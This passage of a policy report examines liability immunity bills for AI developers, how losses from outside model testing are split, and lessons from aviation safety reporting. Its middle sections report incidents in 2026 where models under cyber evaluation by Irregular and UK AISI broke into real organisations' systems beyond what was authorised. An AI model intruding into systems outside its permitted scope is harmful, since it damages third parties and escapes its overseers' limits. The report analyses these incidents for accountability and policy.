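In exchange, the developer would publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report summarising its test results and what it did about the risks. The protocol could be just a high-level summary. It would have to state whether outsiders test the model, but a developer with no outside testers could qualify by stating that. The developer could redact trade secrets and other "proprietary information", a much broader category than the RISE Act allows. It would not have to publish anything new for a model it expected to be no more dangerous than one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

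A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the EU's rules for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. The federal agreement would have had to let the government release information about its evaluations of models already on the market. This was the only part of the bill that might have made new information public. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, and SB 3444 would have accepted compliance with another state's similar law, so OpenAI could probably have gained immunity by publishing documents it already had to publish.

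The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) never got out of committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May.

### The accident under both bills

Neither bill would affect the wholesaler's $2 million claim on the facts of the accident. SB 3444 would not apply because the loss is far below $1 billion. The RISE Act would not apply because a software company repairing its own billing system is not a professional serving a client.

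Now suppose an accountant had been using the agent on a client's books when it broke into the wholesaler's server. The RISE Act would bar the wholesaler's claim against the developer if accountants count as learned professionals under the bill and the break-in counts as an error. The wholesaler could sue the accountant, but might recover nothing if the accountant had been careful. To keep its immunity, the developer would have had to warn accountants before launch that the agent had used a stray password in testing, and that warning might have prevented the accident.

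SB 3444 would protect the developer only if the accident were repeated on a huge scale. Suppose copies of the agent entered the servers of many firms, each firm lost $2 million, and a court added the losses together and treated them as property damage. The developer could owe $998 million if there were 499 victims, but nothing if there were 500 and the losses reached $1 billion, provided that it had met the publication conditions and had not been reckless. The bill has no rule for counting separate incidents, so the developer's lawyers might argue that the damage was greater than the victims claimed.

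The wholesaler would also get less in return under SB 3444. The published report would cover tests for critical harms, so it might not include an agent's use of one password in a simulated network.

### The EU's testing sandboxes

Article 57 of the EU AI Act offers a narrower protection to companies that join a sandbox, a supervised programme for developing and testing an AI system for a limited time before selling it. If a company follows the agreed plan and the supervising authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act. The protection can also cover fines under other laws, such as data protection law, if the officials who enforce those laws took part in the supervision.

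The company stays liable for any damage its testing does to others. If the agent had entered the wholesaler's server during a sandbox trial, the wholesaler could have claimed compensation for all its losses. The state waives only the fine, which for most breaches of the act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

In return, officials see how a product behaves before it goes on sale. They write a report when the trial ends, but may publish it only if the company agrees. The offer is better suited to a small firm whose product screens job applicants than to OpenAI or Anthropic, because the European Commission, rather than a national authority, fines developers for breaching the rules on general-purpose models.

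| Scheme | What outsiders would learn | What victims would lose |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Certifiers: risks and incidents; public: combined results | Claims for injury and property damage, except over intentional misconduct |
| SB 813 as signed | Public: verifiers' methods | Nothing |
| Ohio HB 628 | Verifiers: new risks; public: combined results | Most claims over verified risks, unless they can prove listed misconduct |
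| RISE Act | Public: specifications; professionals: failure modes | Claims against the developer over professional use, except for recklessness or worse |
| SB 3444 | Little beyond what California requires, except perhaps federal test results | Claims over the largest disasters, except for recklessness or worse |
| EU sandboxes | Regulators: behaviour before launch | Nothing |

### Can certification replace the threat of a lawsuit?

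Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued for this exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposed that developers who opt into private certification be protected from tort liability (liability for civil wrongs such as negligence) when customers misuse their models. A group of academics and civil society experts supported SB 813 on similar grounds, telling the Judiciary Committee that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies and that independent experts could keep standards up to date. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* argues that market forces would lead verifiers to focus on the greatest risks.

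The Judiciary Committee expected competition to lower standards, because certifiers that depend on developers for business can attract more of it by being less strict. A certified developer would also have little economic reason to look for dangers outside the certifier's requirements, which the committee called a "check-the-box" approach to safety. The attorney general could have removed a certifier whose certified model caused significant harm, which might have discouraged lax certification. But the committee pointed out that removal was the bill's only penalty for a bad certifier, however serious the misconduct.

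The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned instead that lawmakers might decide too early what the rules should be and who certifies a company's good faith. A poor standard does more damage when meeting it gives a company a complete defence than when a jury can disregard it.

Scholars of AI liability have mostly defended the threat of lawsuits. The Judiciary Committee quoted Guido Noto La Diega and Leonardo Bezerra, who argue in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?* (2024) that AI cannot be safe without a clear liability regime that makes compensation easy to obtain. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes increasing liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Because liability only weakly deters developers that could not pay for a catastrophe, he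 would let courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where the developer had also risked one.

The same problem might mean that immunity for a pandemic removes little deterrence, and a defender of SB 3444 could argue this for catastrophes in general. The argument fails at the bill's threshold, because Google could pay a $1 billion judgment and would presumably spend money to avoid one.

Supporters also promise developers legal certainty. According to the RISE Act's findings, unclear liability holds back the use of AI in medicine, law and finance. But a claimant can allege recklessness and demand the developer's test results to prove it, so a developer covered by the RISE Act or SB 3444 might still go through discovery. The first version of SB 813 would have ended more suits early because it protected reckless developers too. It is hard to give developers much more certainty without also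 protecting recklessness, which almost nobody wants to do.

### Who would compensate the victims?

The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members bring such suits for a living, objected that people would lose their rights even if a certifier had set inadequate standards. A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity gave the example of a certified armed drone that accidentally shoots down an airliner. In that case, the developer would owe nothing unless it had intended to shoot the airliner down.

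Under the RISE Act, victims can still sue the professional who used the AI, who often carries malpractice insurance. This helps when the professional could have caught the error, but if a careful doctor could not have seen the fault, the patient may have nobody to sue successfully. Under SB 3444, the remaining defendant might be a terrorist with a home-made weapon, who is unlikely to be able to pay $1 billion in damages. None of these bills would create a compensation fund, unlike some of the older schemes for nuclear power and vaccines.

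### Would immunity bring developers in?

The strongest practical argument for immunity is that developers need a reward for seeking voluntary certification. In January 2026, after SB 813 had lost its legal protection, the technology trade association TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". But TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had also opposed the earlier version, which offered near-total immunity. They wanted established standards bodies and clearer criteria, and they objected to the exclusion of industry from the certifiers. Trade associations don't speak for every developer, but their opposition suggests that even a large legal reward may not win over developers who dislike the certification scheme.

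By July 2026, after the immunity was removed from the bill, two consumer groups, the Consumer Attorneys and the Children's Advocacy Institute, no longer appeared among its registered opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

Illinois is a better comparison because its legislature considered both approaches in the same session. SB 3444 failed, but legislators passed SB 315, which requires annual audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Auditors get access to whatever they reasonably need, the attorney general can read their reports, and the public gets a summary. The Assembly committee notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, although the committee's summary of the bill mentions no immunity. The audit requirements take effect in 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois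 advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, so nobody yet knows how candid the companies will be. Still, SB 315 promises the state much more information than SB 3444 called for, without victims giving up any legal claims.

In 2024 Anthropic wanted to work out third-party testing gradually, but by June 2026 Amodei was calling for mandatory testing that could block a model's release. The company's proposed framework would give evaluators its unredacted risk reports and let them publish their concerns. Giving such a company immunity would deny victims compensation in return for testing it already says it wants. Immunity makes more sense for developers outside any testing mandate, such as the smaller firms covered by the RISE Act.

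In their auditing proposal, Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices and the protection avoids "a liability gap". These safe harbours would protect the people who do the testing, without requiring accident victims to give up compensation in return for a developer's cooperation. Ball and Weil, who disagree about how much liability developers should face, both co-wrote the proposal, though its co-authors do not all endorse every claim in it.

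## Who pays when outside testing of a model causes damage?

Testing a model can cause damage. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI entered real organisations' computer systems while an outside firm was testing them. Restrictions on the use of a report apply to information that the developer has handed over, so they would not stop the victims from suing over the intrusions. How much the developer ends up paying depends on who is liable to the victims and on what the developer and the tester agreed beforehand.

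### What can go wrong, and who is liable

If a model harms a third party during testing, the victim can generally sue anyone whose carelessness contributed. An evaluator that left the test connected to the internet is the obvious defendant. A developer that hires the evaluator as an independent contractor isn't usually liable for the evaluator's mistakes, but it can be liable for its own, such as supplying a model with its safeguards switched off without asking where it would run. A contract between the two can settle which of them reimburses the other, but it can't take away the victim's claim.

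An evaluator that leaks the model's weights or the developer's trade secrets would be liable to the developer for breaking their confidentiality agreement, and perhaps under trade-secret law. Evaluators often try to cap their liability at a multiple of the fee, and developers often insist that the cap not apply to leaks. But even uncapped liability is worth little to the developer if the weights cost billions of dollars to produce and the evaluator is a small nonprofit that could not pay. Preventing leaks is therefore more useful than negotiating liability for them. Brundage and colleagues suggest, for example, showing some material to only part of the auditing team, on site and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement.

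The evaluator may also do something the developer's terms forbid. The developer can then close the evaluator's account or sue for breach of contract, and in some cases computer-misuse law applies too. A developer can promise not to sue. Paid evaluators can negotiate this promise along with the scope of the test, while an independent researcher has only the standard terms of service.

Finally, the published result may be wrong. A false alarm reduces the developer's sales, but in the US a company suing over false claims about its product usually has to prove that the claims were false, that the speaker was at fault and that it lost specific sums. False reassurance harms people who relied on it. Courts tend to limit liability for careless misinformation to those the evaluator knew would rely on it, such as a hospital that commissioned the report, so most readers could not sue. An evaluator can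 ask the developer to indemnify it for errors that came from the developer's data. The developer can ask to check the report before publication, which catches mistakes but also gives the developer a chance to soften the findings. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

### How a contract moves a $2 million loss

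Suppose the agent in the invented incident deleted the plumbing wholesaler's records during an outside evaluator's test. A court finds the evaluator 70% at fault for leaving the test online and the developer 30% at fault for not checking. It lets the wholesaler collect the whole $2 million from either one, as courts in some US states would. The wholesaler collects from the developer, which is richer, and the developer then seeks reimbursement from the evaluator. The evaluator has $600,000 of its own and an insurance policy that pays up to $1 million.

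| What the contract provides | Evaluator and its insurer pay | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about losses | $1.4m | $0.6m |
| A $500,000 cap on everything the evaluator owes the developer | $0.5m | $1.5m |
| The evaluator indemnifies the developer | $1.6m, which is all it has | $0.4m |
| The developer indemnifies the evaluator | $0 | $2m |
| Each promises not to sue the other | $0 | $2m |

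The wholesaler receives $2 million in every row. The mutual promise not to sue leaves the loss with whichever company the wholesaler chose to collect from. If the wholesaler had gone to the evaluator first, the last row would show the evaluator bearing the loss.

The full indemnity from the evaluator saves the developer $200,000 compared with no clause, and bankrupts the evaluator. A developer that demands one from every tester will probably end up with a few large firms, since a university group or a nonprofit can't credibly promise to pay. An indemnity from the developer lets small evaluators take part, but it gives them less reason to secure the test and makes them dependent on the company they are supposed to judge.

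It would make sense for each side to bear the losses it can best prevent. The evaluator controls the test environment, and the developer knows more about the model. But this works only if they agree on how the test is set up, which was the problem in 2026.

### The tests that Irregular ran

Irregular is a security firm that tests models for several leading developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes the first of Irregular's accidents to become public. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations, either from Irregular's test environment or while interacting with it.

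Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment did have it. Anthropic attributes this to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and says that neither knew about the fault, but that both could have caught it by checking the connections beforehand or reading the logs more thoroughly. A victim who sued could use those statements to help argue that both companies had been careless.

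In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular admits more specifically that its engineers gave a fictional target company a name that matched a real domain, and that their check missed the match. But Irregular also says that realistic tests sometimes need internet access, and that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. A court might ask who set that timetable. The developer could bear some of the responsibility for a hurried check if it wanted the results in two days.

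The other developers blamed Irregular's side of the arrangement. Meta's spokesperson said its model broke into an outside service because Irregular had misconfigured something, according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. OpenAI (2026) likewise said that the test environment in which its model exploited a real website was misconfigured. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

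| Developer | Who was harmed | Who gave notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, one of which lost control of several hundred rows of live data | Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the organisations on 27 July |
| OpenAI | The owner of one website | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
| Meta | One outside service | Irregular told the developers in late July |
| Google | Three companies | Irregular told the developers in late July |

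These rows may count some victims twice, because Irregular says models from several of its customers targeted the same real domain. The domain's owner might struggle to show which developer's model caused which part of its loss, although Irregular would be a sensible defendant in any case.

Irregular and OpenAI both say the affected parties were notified, but neither says by whom. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, so they could not have brought a claim if the company had kept quiet. Developers have the strongest legal reason to want protection for this kind of disclosure, and Anthropic made it when no special protection was available.

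Nobody has said who paid. Anthropic says it is helping the organisations it reached to repair the damage, and Irregular says it is working to "address any impact". Anthropic, Irregular and OpenAI do not mention compensation, insurance or an indemnity. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but this concerns its own testing procedures and is not an offer to pay. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when asked whether any victim was considering legal action.

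The known lawsuits over intrusions by AI agents come from others. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) describes two against OpenAI, one from Florida and one from a nonprofit suing under California's anti-hacking and unfair-competition laws. Hugging Face is not a party to the nonprofit's suit, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, citing autonomous cyberattacks among other dangers. But Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order rather than damages and does not name Irregular as a defendant. These cases are therefore unlikely to settle how a developer and an evaluator should divide a victim's loss.

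The companies may have agreed privately on how to split the cost. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant this kind of access through bespoke contracts whose terms are rarely public. OpenAI has said it will review how it agrees with testers on a test's scope, isolation from the internet, monitoring, and notice of incidents. Irregular plans to document each test's set-up with its customers. Written duties like these would help a court or arbitrator decide who had failed to meet them, even if the contract had no indemnity.

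### Can evaluators buy insurance?

An indemnity from a testing firm is worth no more than the firm's assets and insurance. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million, though a valuation is not money that a victim can collect. The $80 million would easily cover damage to a few websites, but it would fall far short of the losses from stolen weights or a serious attack on a hospital network.

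Ordinary accidents look insurable. Anthropic found three incidents in its 141,006 runs. If each had cost $2 million, the average loss would have been about $43 a run, or roughly $213,000 for an evaluation of 5,000 runs. A developer could add that to the evaluator's fee without much difficulty. The true figure is very uncertain, because better controls should make accidents rarer and stronger models could make them worse.

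An insurance policy's exclusions may matter as much as its coverage limit. General liability policies commonly exclude damage to electronic data, so an evaluator would need cyber or professional liability cover. Many policies also exclude liability that the policyholder took on only by signing a contract, so an insurer could refuse to cover what the policyholder owes under a generous indemnity.

How much an insurer pays can also depend on how it counts incidents. Irregular says that the cases the developers disclosed all involved the same underlying issue. Woodward, an expert quoted by The Record, objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Suppose an evaluator's policy pays up to $1 million per incident and $5 million a year, and four developers' models each cause $1 million of damage. The insurer pays $1 million if it counts one incident, or $4 million,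 less a deductible for each, if it counts four. An evaluator that tells the public it had one accident might therefore later want its insurer to count four.

Insurance is least likely to work for catastrophes. According to the November complaint, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs quote this to show how dangerous the technology is, but companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves from investors. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Insurers find it hard to set a price when they don't know how often accidents will happen or who will be liable.

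Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require explicit AI cover when buying from frontier developers. That requirement could leave a victim with someone who can pay for the damage. Congress could instead shield testers from liability, as the FRONTIER Act would for licensed verifiers, but the victim could then not sue the tester.

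### When the tester is a government

UK AISI had its own accident in July. According to OpenAI, the institute gave the models internet access to make the test realistic and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It named the networks the models could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. UK AISI later identified this omission as a possible cause. Of the 19 unauthorised events, two involved OpenAI's model and the other 17 involved another developer's.

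UK AISI detected the activity on 28 July, contained it within about an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI's account covers what the institute had authorised the models to do, but not who would have compensated a victim. Under ordinary British law, a person harmed by a government employee's carelessness can sue the government much as they could sue a private employer. A developer that had agreed to lower its safeguards could be sued as well. UK departments can give indemnities, but they generally need Treasury approval for unusual ones and must tell Parliament about large ones.

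CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which often works with companies under cooperative research and development agreements. A particular contract may not be public, but the statute behind these agreements is, and it protects a developer's confidentiality fairly well. The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company, and it can withhold commercially sensitive results of the joint work from public-records requests for up to five years. A separate law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority. If a CAISI testing agreement takes this form, the developer gets these protections without having to negotiate them.

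The same statute helps much less with losses. It lets a laboratory contribute staff, equipment and services to the joint work, but not give the company money, which an indemnity would commit it to do.

A broader obstacle is the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal officials to commit the government to spending more than Congress has appropriated. An official who promised to cover "any loss" from a leak of model weights could not know whether the agency would have enough money to pay. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, has therefore long treated open-ended indemnities as unlawful unless a statute authorises them. An agency may be able to promise to cover losses up to a fixed maximum if it has the legal authority and reserves the money.

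Congress has made exceptions, including a 1958 law that allows some agencies to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks in work connected with national defence. Applying it to a voluntary test of a commercial chatbot would be hard to justify, though perhaps less so for a test of whether a model can help build weapons. Where the law doesn't apply, CAISI would need a new statute to offer an indemnity that might attract a reluctant developer.

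People harmed by a federal test can sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act for the negligence of its employees, and Congress has created a permanent fund to pay the judgments. But the act excludes punitive damages and the negligence of independent contractors. It also excludes decisions that involve policy judgment, and the government might argue that choosing a realistic test over a safer one was such a decision. If CAISI published a mistaken result, the developer would probably have no claim, because the act excludes claims for misrepresentation and defamation.

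A developer that uses a federal tester therefore takes on the risk of a leak or a false alarm, which it could partly shift to a private tester. In return, the federal tester has less commercial reason to flatter or embarrass the developer.

### Protection for independent researchers

Researchers without a contract face a different danger, that the developer will act against them. In a 2024 proposal published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors argue that the leading companies' terms of service prohibit independent research into most of the sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or appeal.

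The paper describes plausible ways in which fear distorts research, such as people testing milder attacks or telling only a few friends what they have found. It also reports that well-connected researchers get into access programmes while others get no reply. Its evidence is the co-authors' own experience and informal discussions with colleagues, so it can't show how common these problems are.

Longpre and his co-authors ask developers for two commitments. The legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from legal action, provided that the researcher follows the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account, because a company can end most research by closing an account, without suing anyone. A developer could let universities or nonprofits decide who gets a research account, or offer a transparent appeal against suspensions.

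The first commitment, which the paper describes as "indemnifying" research, is closer to a promise not to sue. If a researcher's experiment deleted the wholesaler's records, the commitment would not require the developer to pay the $2 million.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 supporting a safe harbour for AI researchers. But *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that many corporate legal teams were averse to the risk, and that several companies said they would not change their policies until the government made them. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre asked Congress to extend a proposed safe harbour for social media research to AI. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

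Developers invite some reports. OpenAI, for example, encourages good-faith research into security vulnerabilities and pays rewards for it. But these invitations often cover less than researchers test. *FLARE-AI* surveyed 12 reporting channels and found that Google's rewards programme for AI flaws accepted three of its four categories of prompt attack and sent reports about harmful content elsewhere. Only three of the channels allowed anonymous reports, and of those only Anthropic's was run by a developer. Researchers who doubt a company's promise can fall back on anonymity, although the company may still recognise the account that ran the test.

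HackerOne (2026), which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other organisations, launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January. An organisation that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its AI systems and promises not to take legal action over it. According to HackerOne's guide, the organisation should not decide by itself whether a researcher acted in good faith, and cannot withdraw the protection afterwards. These terms are valuable because researchers could not rely on a promise that the organisation could reinterpret after an embarrassing finding.

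HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for conventional security research by default in new programmes, but organisations have to opt in to the AI version. Opting in doesn't widen the list of systems an organisation allows people to test. The definition of good faith also requires researchers to design their work to avoid harming anyone, so a careless experiment on the open internet might not qualify.

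A company can make promises only for itself, so the victim of an experiment can still sue the researcher, and a prosecutor can still bring charges. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, as CyberScoop recounts, but research into bias or harmful answers does not clearly count as security research. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to possess whatever the researcher's purpose. Only one of the 12 reporting channels in the *FLARE-AI* survey gave guidance on what to do with it.

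### Can protecting testers replace protecting developers?

A safe harbour for researchers removes only the developer's right to sue them, so the public gives up much less than it would under conditional immunity for developers.

More outside testing may worsen a developer's legal position, however, because it produces more warnings that a claimant can later cite. Some of the legal teams that Klyman and colleagues describe as risk averse may have had this in mind, as well as hackers posing as researchers. A developer might be more willing to accept such testing if a use restriction also covered the resulting reports, but no confidentiality rule can cover a published finding.

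For models already on the market, protecting testers can replace much of what a reluctant developer would otherwise have to volunteer, because researchers can buy access like any other customer and need the company only not to interfere. The 2024 proposal is specifically for released systems. It would not have given an outsider the unreleased Anthropic model that entered a real company's systems, the logs that revealed the intrusion, or the other 141,000 runs needed to judge how unusual it was. Someone would still have to persuade or compel the developer to share those.

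## Did legal protection increase safety reporting in aviation and medicine?

Legal protection probably increased safety reporting in aviation, although the evidence is stronger for keeping reports confidential than for waiving penalties. In American medicine, Congress gave hospitals a strong legal privilege in 2005, and more than half were taking part by 2019. But other rules had pushed them to join, and participation figures don't measure how many reports the privilege produced.

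### How the US aviation system works

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts voluntary reports of mistakes and hazards from anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a circular from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

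The FAA turned to NASA because its own reporting programme had failed. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people, and the following May the FAA began offering immunity to pilots and controllers who reported problems promptly. The Air Line Pilots Association was sceptical and wanted a third party to handle the reports, according to the FAA's official chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's blog post *FAA History Lesson* (2007). Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that most aviation organisations opposed the programme, partly because their members believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study. NASA's main qualification was that it was a research organisation "without regulatory or enforcement authority", as *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes it. NASA took over in April 1976.

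A report goes through these steps:

1. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it on with the reporter's name attached.
2. An analyst reads the remaining reports and may telephone the reporter for details. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call.
3. NASA removes the name and other identifying details, and returns a slip to the reporter as proof of filing.
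4. The anonymous report goes into a database. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.
5. If the FAA learns of the same event from another source, it can investigate and record a violation. It imposes no fine or suspension if the person proves that they filed a report in time.

According to NASA, the waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the person filed a report within ten days and had no violations in the previous five years, and the event did not involve a crime, an accident or doubts about the person's competence.

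Eisenbraun describes a typical success. A pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night was told to descend to 3,500 feet at his discretion. After asking at least three times, he learned that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report, so it told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

ASRS therefore combines a use restriction with a reduced penalty, but neither affects lawsuits. The waiver protects a person who could lose a licence, whereas an AI developer is a company that fears damages, and the FAA's waiver would not affect the plumbing wholesaler's $2 million claim. Schemes in which companies report their own violations to a regulator are a closer comparison.

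### Was it the waiver or NASA?

The counts below come from *NASA aviation safety reporting system* for the first quarter, Eisenbraun for the late 1970s, *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* for the 1990s and NASA (2016) for 2015. The last two rows come from General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA Reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023), which put the 2023 total 52% above 2020's.

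| Period | Reports to ASRS |
|---|---|
| First quarter of operation, 1976 | 1,464 |
| Late 1970s | More than 5,000 a year |
| Mid-1990s | About 32,000 a year |
| 2015 | 92,228 |
| 2020 | About 66,000 |
| 2023 | More than 100,000 expected |

The designers had expected 2,000 reports a year. But most of the growth came after the FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979, so the waiver alone can't explain it. Air traffic also grew over the same decades, and online filing made reporting easier. The jump after 2020 was largely a recovery from the pandemic.

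The 1976 handover from the FAA to NASA is more informative. Both programmes promised immunity, but Eisenbraun writes that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, which suggests that the recipient mattered a great deal. But he gives no count for the FAA's programme, and other things changed with the handover. The main aviation organisations agreed to recommend the new system after the FAA dropped airline names and aircraft models from the database. The waiver may also have become more generous. An early FAA circular on ASRS waived discipline for everyone involved in a reported incident, whereas the chronology describes the 1975 offer as covering those who filed.

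Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, tried to abolish the waiver in 1979 while keeping reports anonymous. He argued that anonymity was enough to protect people who filed reports, and that the waiver let people escape punishment for violations that others had witnessed. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and was unable to take another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of the waiver. At least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Kaplow and Shavell's theory supports part of Bond's complaint, since letting people confess without penalty weakens deterrence.

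Representative John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, found that the agency had caused much of the problem. In about 28% of the blocked cases, it had failed to ask NASA within 45 days whether anyone had filed a report. Aviation groups also protested, and Bond accepted a compromise. From then on, the waiver covered only the person who filed and excluded people with earlier violations, and the FAA could record a violation even when it imposed no penalty.

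Reporting continued after the change. NASA had received about 17,000 reports before it, and a later FAA circular gives a total of more than 42,000, with no breach of confidentiality. But this is a weak test of whether the waiver mattered. First-time violators could still receive the waiver, and everyone involved in an incident now had a reason to file because one person's report no longer protected anyone else.

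ASRS managers found in 1978 that only about 3% of reports concerned matters the FAA was pursuing. Nearly all reporters therefore got no direct benefit from the waiver, although some may have filed in case they later needed it. The FAA warns that people may report to reduce their culpability, but says this is becoming less common as confidence in the programme grows.

The share of reports from controllers also fell sharply, which the totals don't show. Controllers sent in 44.5% of roughly the first 14,000 reports, but only about 3% (83 of 2,568) in March 1996, according to NASA (1996). The narrower waiver may have contributed, because a controller's report no longer protected the pilot. But the FAA had also fired three-quarters of its controllers after a strike in 1981, which probably made their successors trust management less.

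### The near-collision study of 1968 to 1971

The earlier study that had made pilots so suspicious resembles a test of legal protection, because the FAA granted immunity and later withdrew it. The agency had been asking pilots to report near collisions since 1959. It came to believe that many kept quiet for fear of punishment and that others left out useful details, according to FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968). For one year it promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision, even if the report or a later investigation revealed a violation. It also promised to withhold the report from the public if the reporter asked in writing.

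Eisenbraun writes that after the FAA revoked the immunity, reports fell dramatically and the agency abandoned the system because it was learning so little. He gives no counts, and his source is testimony from the 1979 hearing on ASRS, where aviation groups were arguing to keep the waiver.

He also seems to have the date wrong. He has immunity ending about a year after it began, but the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended it through 1971, and the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) confirms that it lasted until then. None of these circulars gives counts either. According to the chronology, the FAA ended the policy for a different reason: later data had confirmed the first year's findings, and the agency saw no need to continue.

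Other things changed at the same time as the immunity. In 1968 the FAA introduced a postage-free form, and controllers stopped asking pilots over the radio whether they intended to file an official report, a question that may have discouraged some of them from reporting. In 1972 the agency cancelled the form. It still invited reports and promised that any corrective action would be "of a positive rather than disciplinary nature". If reporting did collapse, pilots may have doubted this promise, or they may have stopped because the special study was over. Without counts of reports, the episode shows only that people in the industry believed immunity was essential, though it is often cited as evidence that immunity is essential.

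### Denmark's change of law

Denmark provides better evidence about confidentiality. In 1997, freedom-of-information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines and other operators objected, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority additional information. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to slides from the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007).

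In 2001 the Danish parliament voted unanimously for a new flight safety reporting system. The law forbids the authorities to disclose a report or use it to prosecute the person who filed it, according to a Danish paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* states that breaking the confidentiality rule is an offence.

The Danish paper reports a "clear improvement in reporting" after two years. The figure usually quoted comes from Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, where reports are said to have risen from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the new system also made reporting compulsory and sorted reports into new categories, so the increase probably reflects the new requirements as well as people feeling safer about reporting.

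The fall in 1998 is therefore more persuasive evidence than the rise after 2001. Reporters had lost their confidentiality, and the authority mentions no new penalty that might have deterred them. But the evidence is still a comparison of two years, and the authority made it while explaining why it had wanted the law changed.

Criminal prosecution may discourage reporting even when it ends without punishment. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, blames prosecution for a "don't get caught" culture, as Moxon reported for FlightGlobal. Its example is a 1998 incident in Amsterdam, when an airliner abandoned take-off because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. A court found three controllers partly to blame but did not punish them.

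### Do more reports mean safer flying?

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. Moore (1987) writes in *Aviation Safety* that after the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike, the FAA cited falling numbers of near-collision reports as evidence that flying was at least as safe as before. A consumer group then obtained the raw records from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many reports that had never reached the database. The FAA raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475, and for 1984 from 299 to 589.

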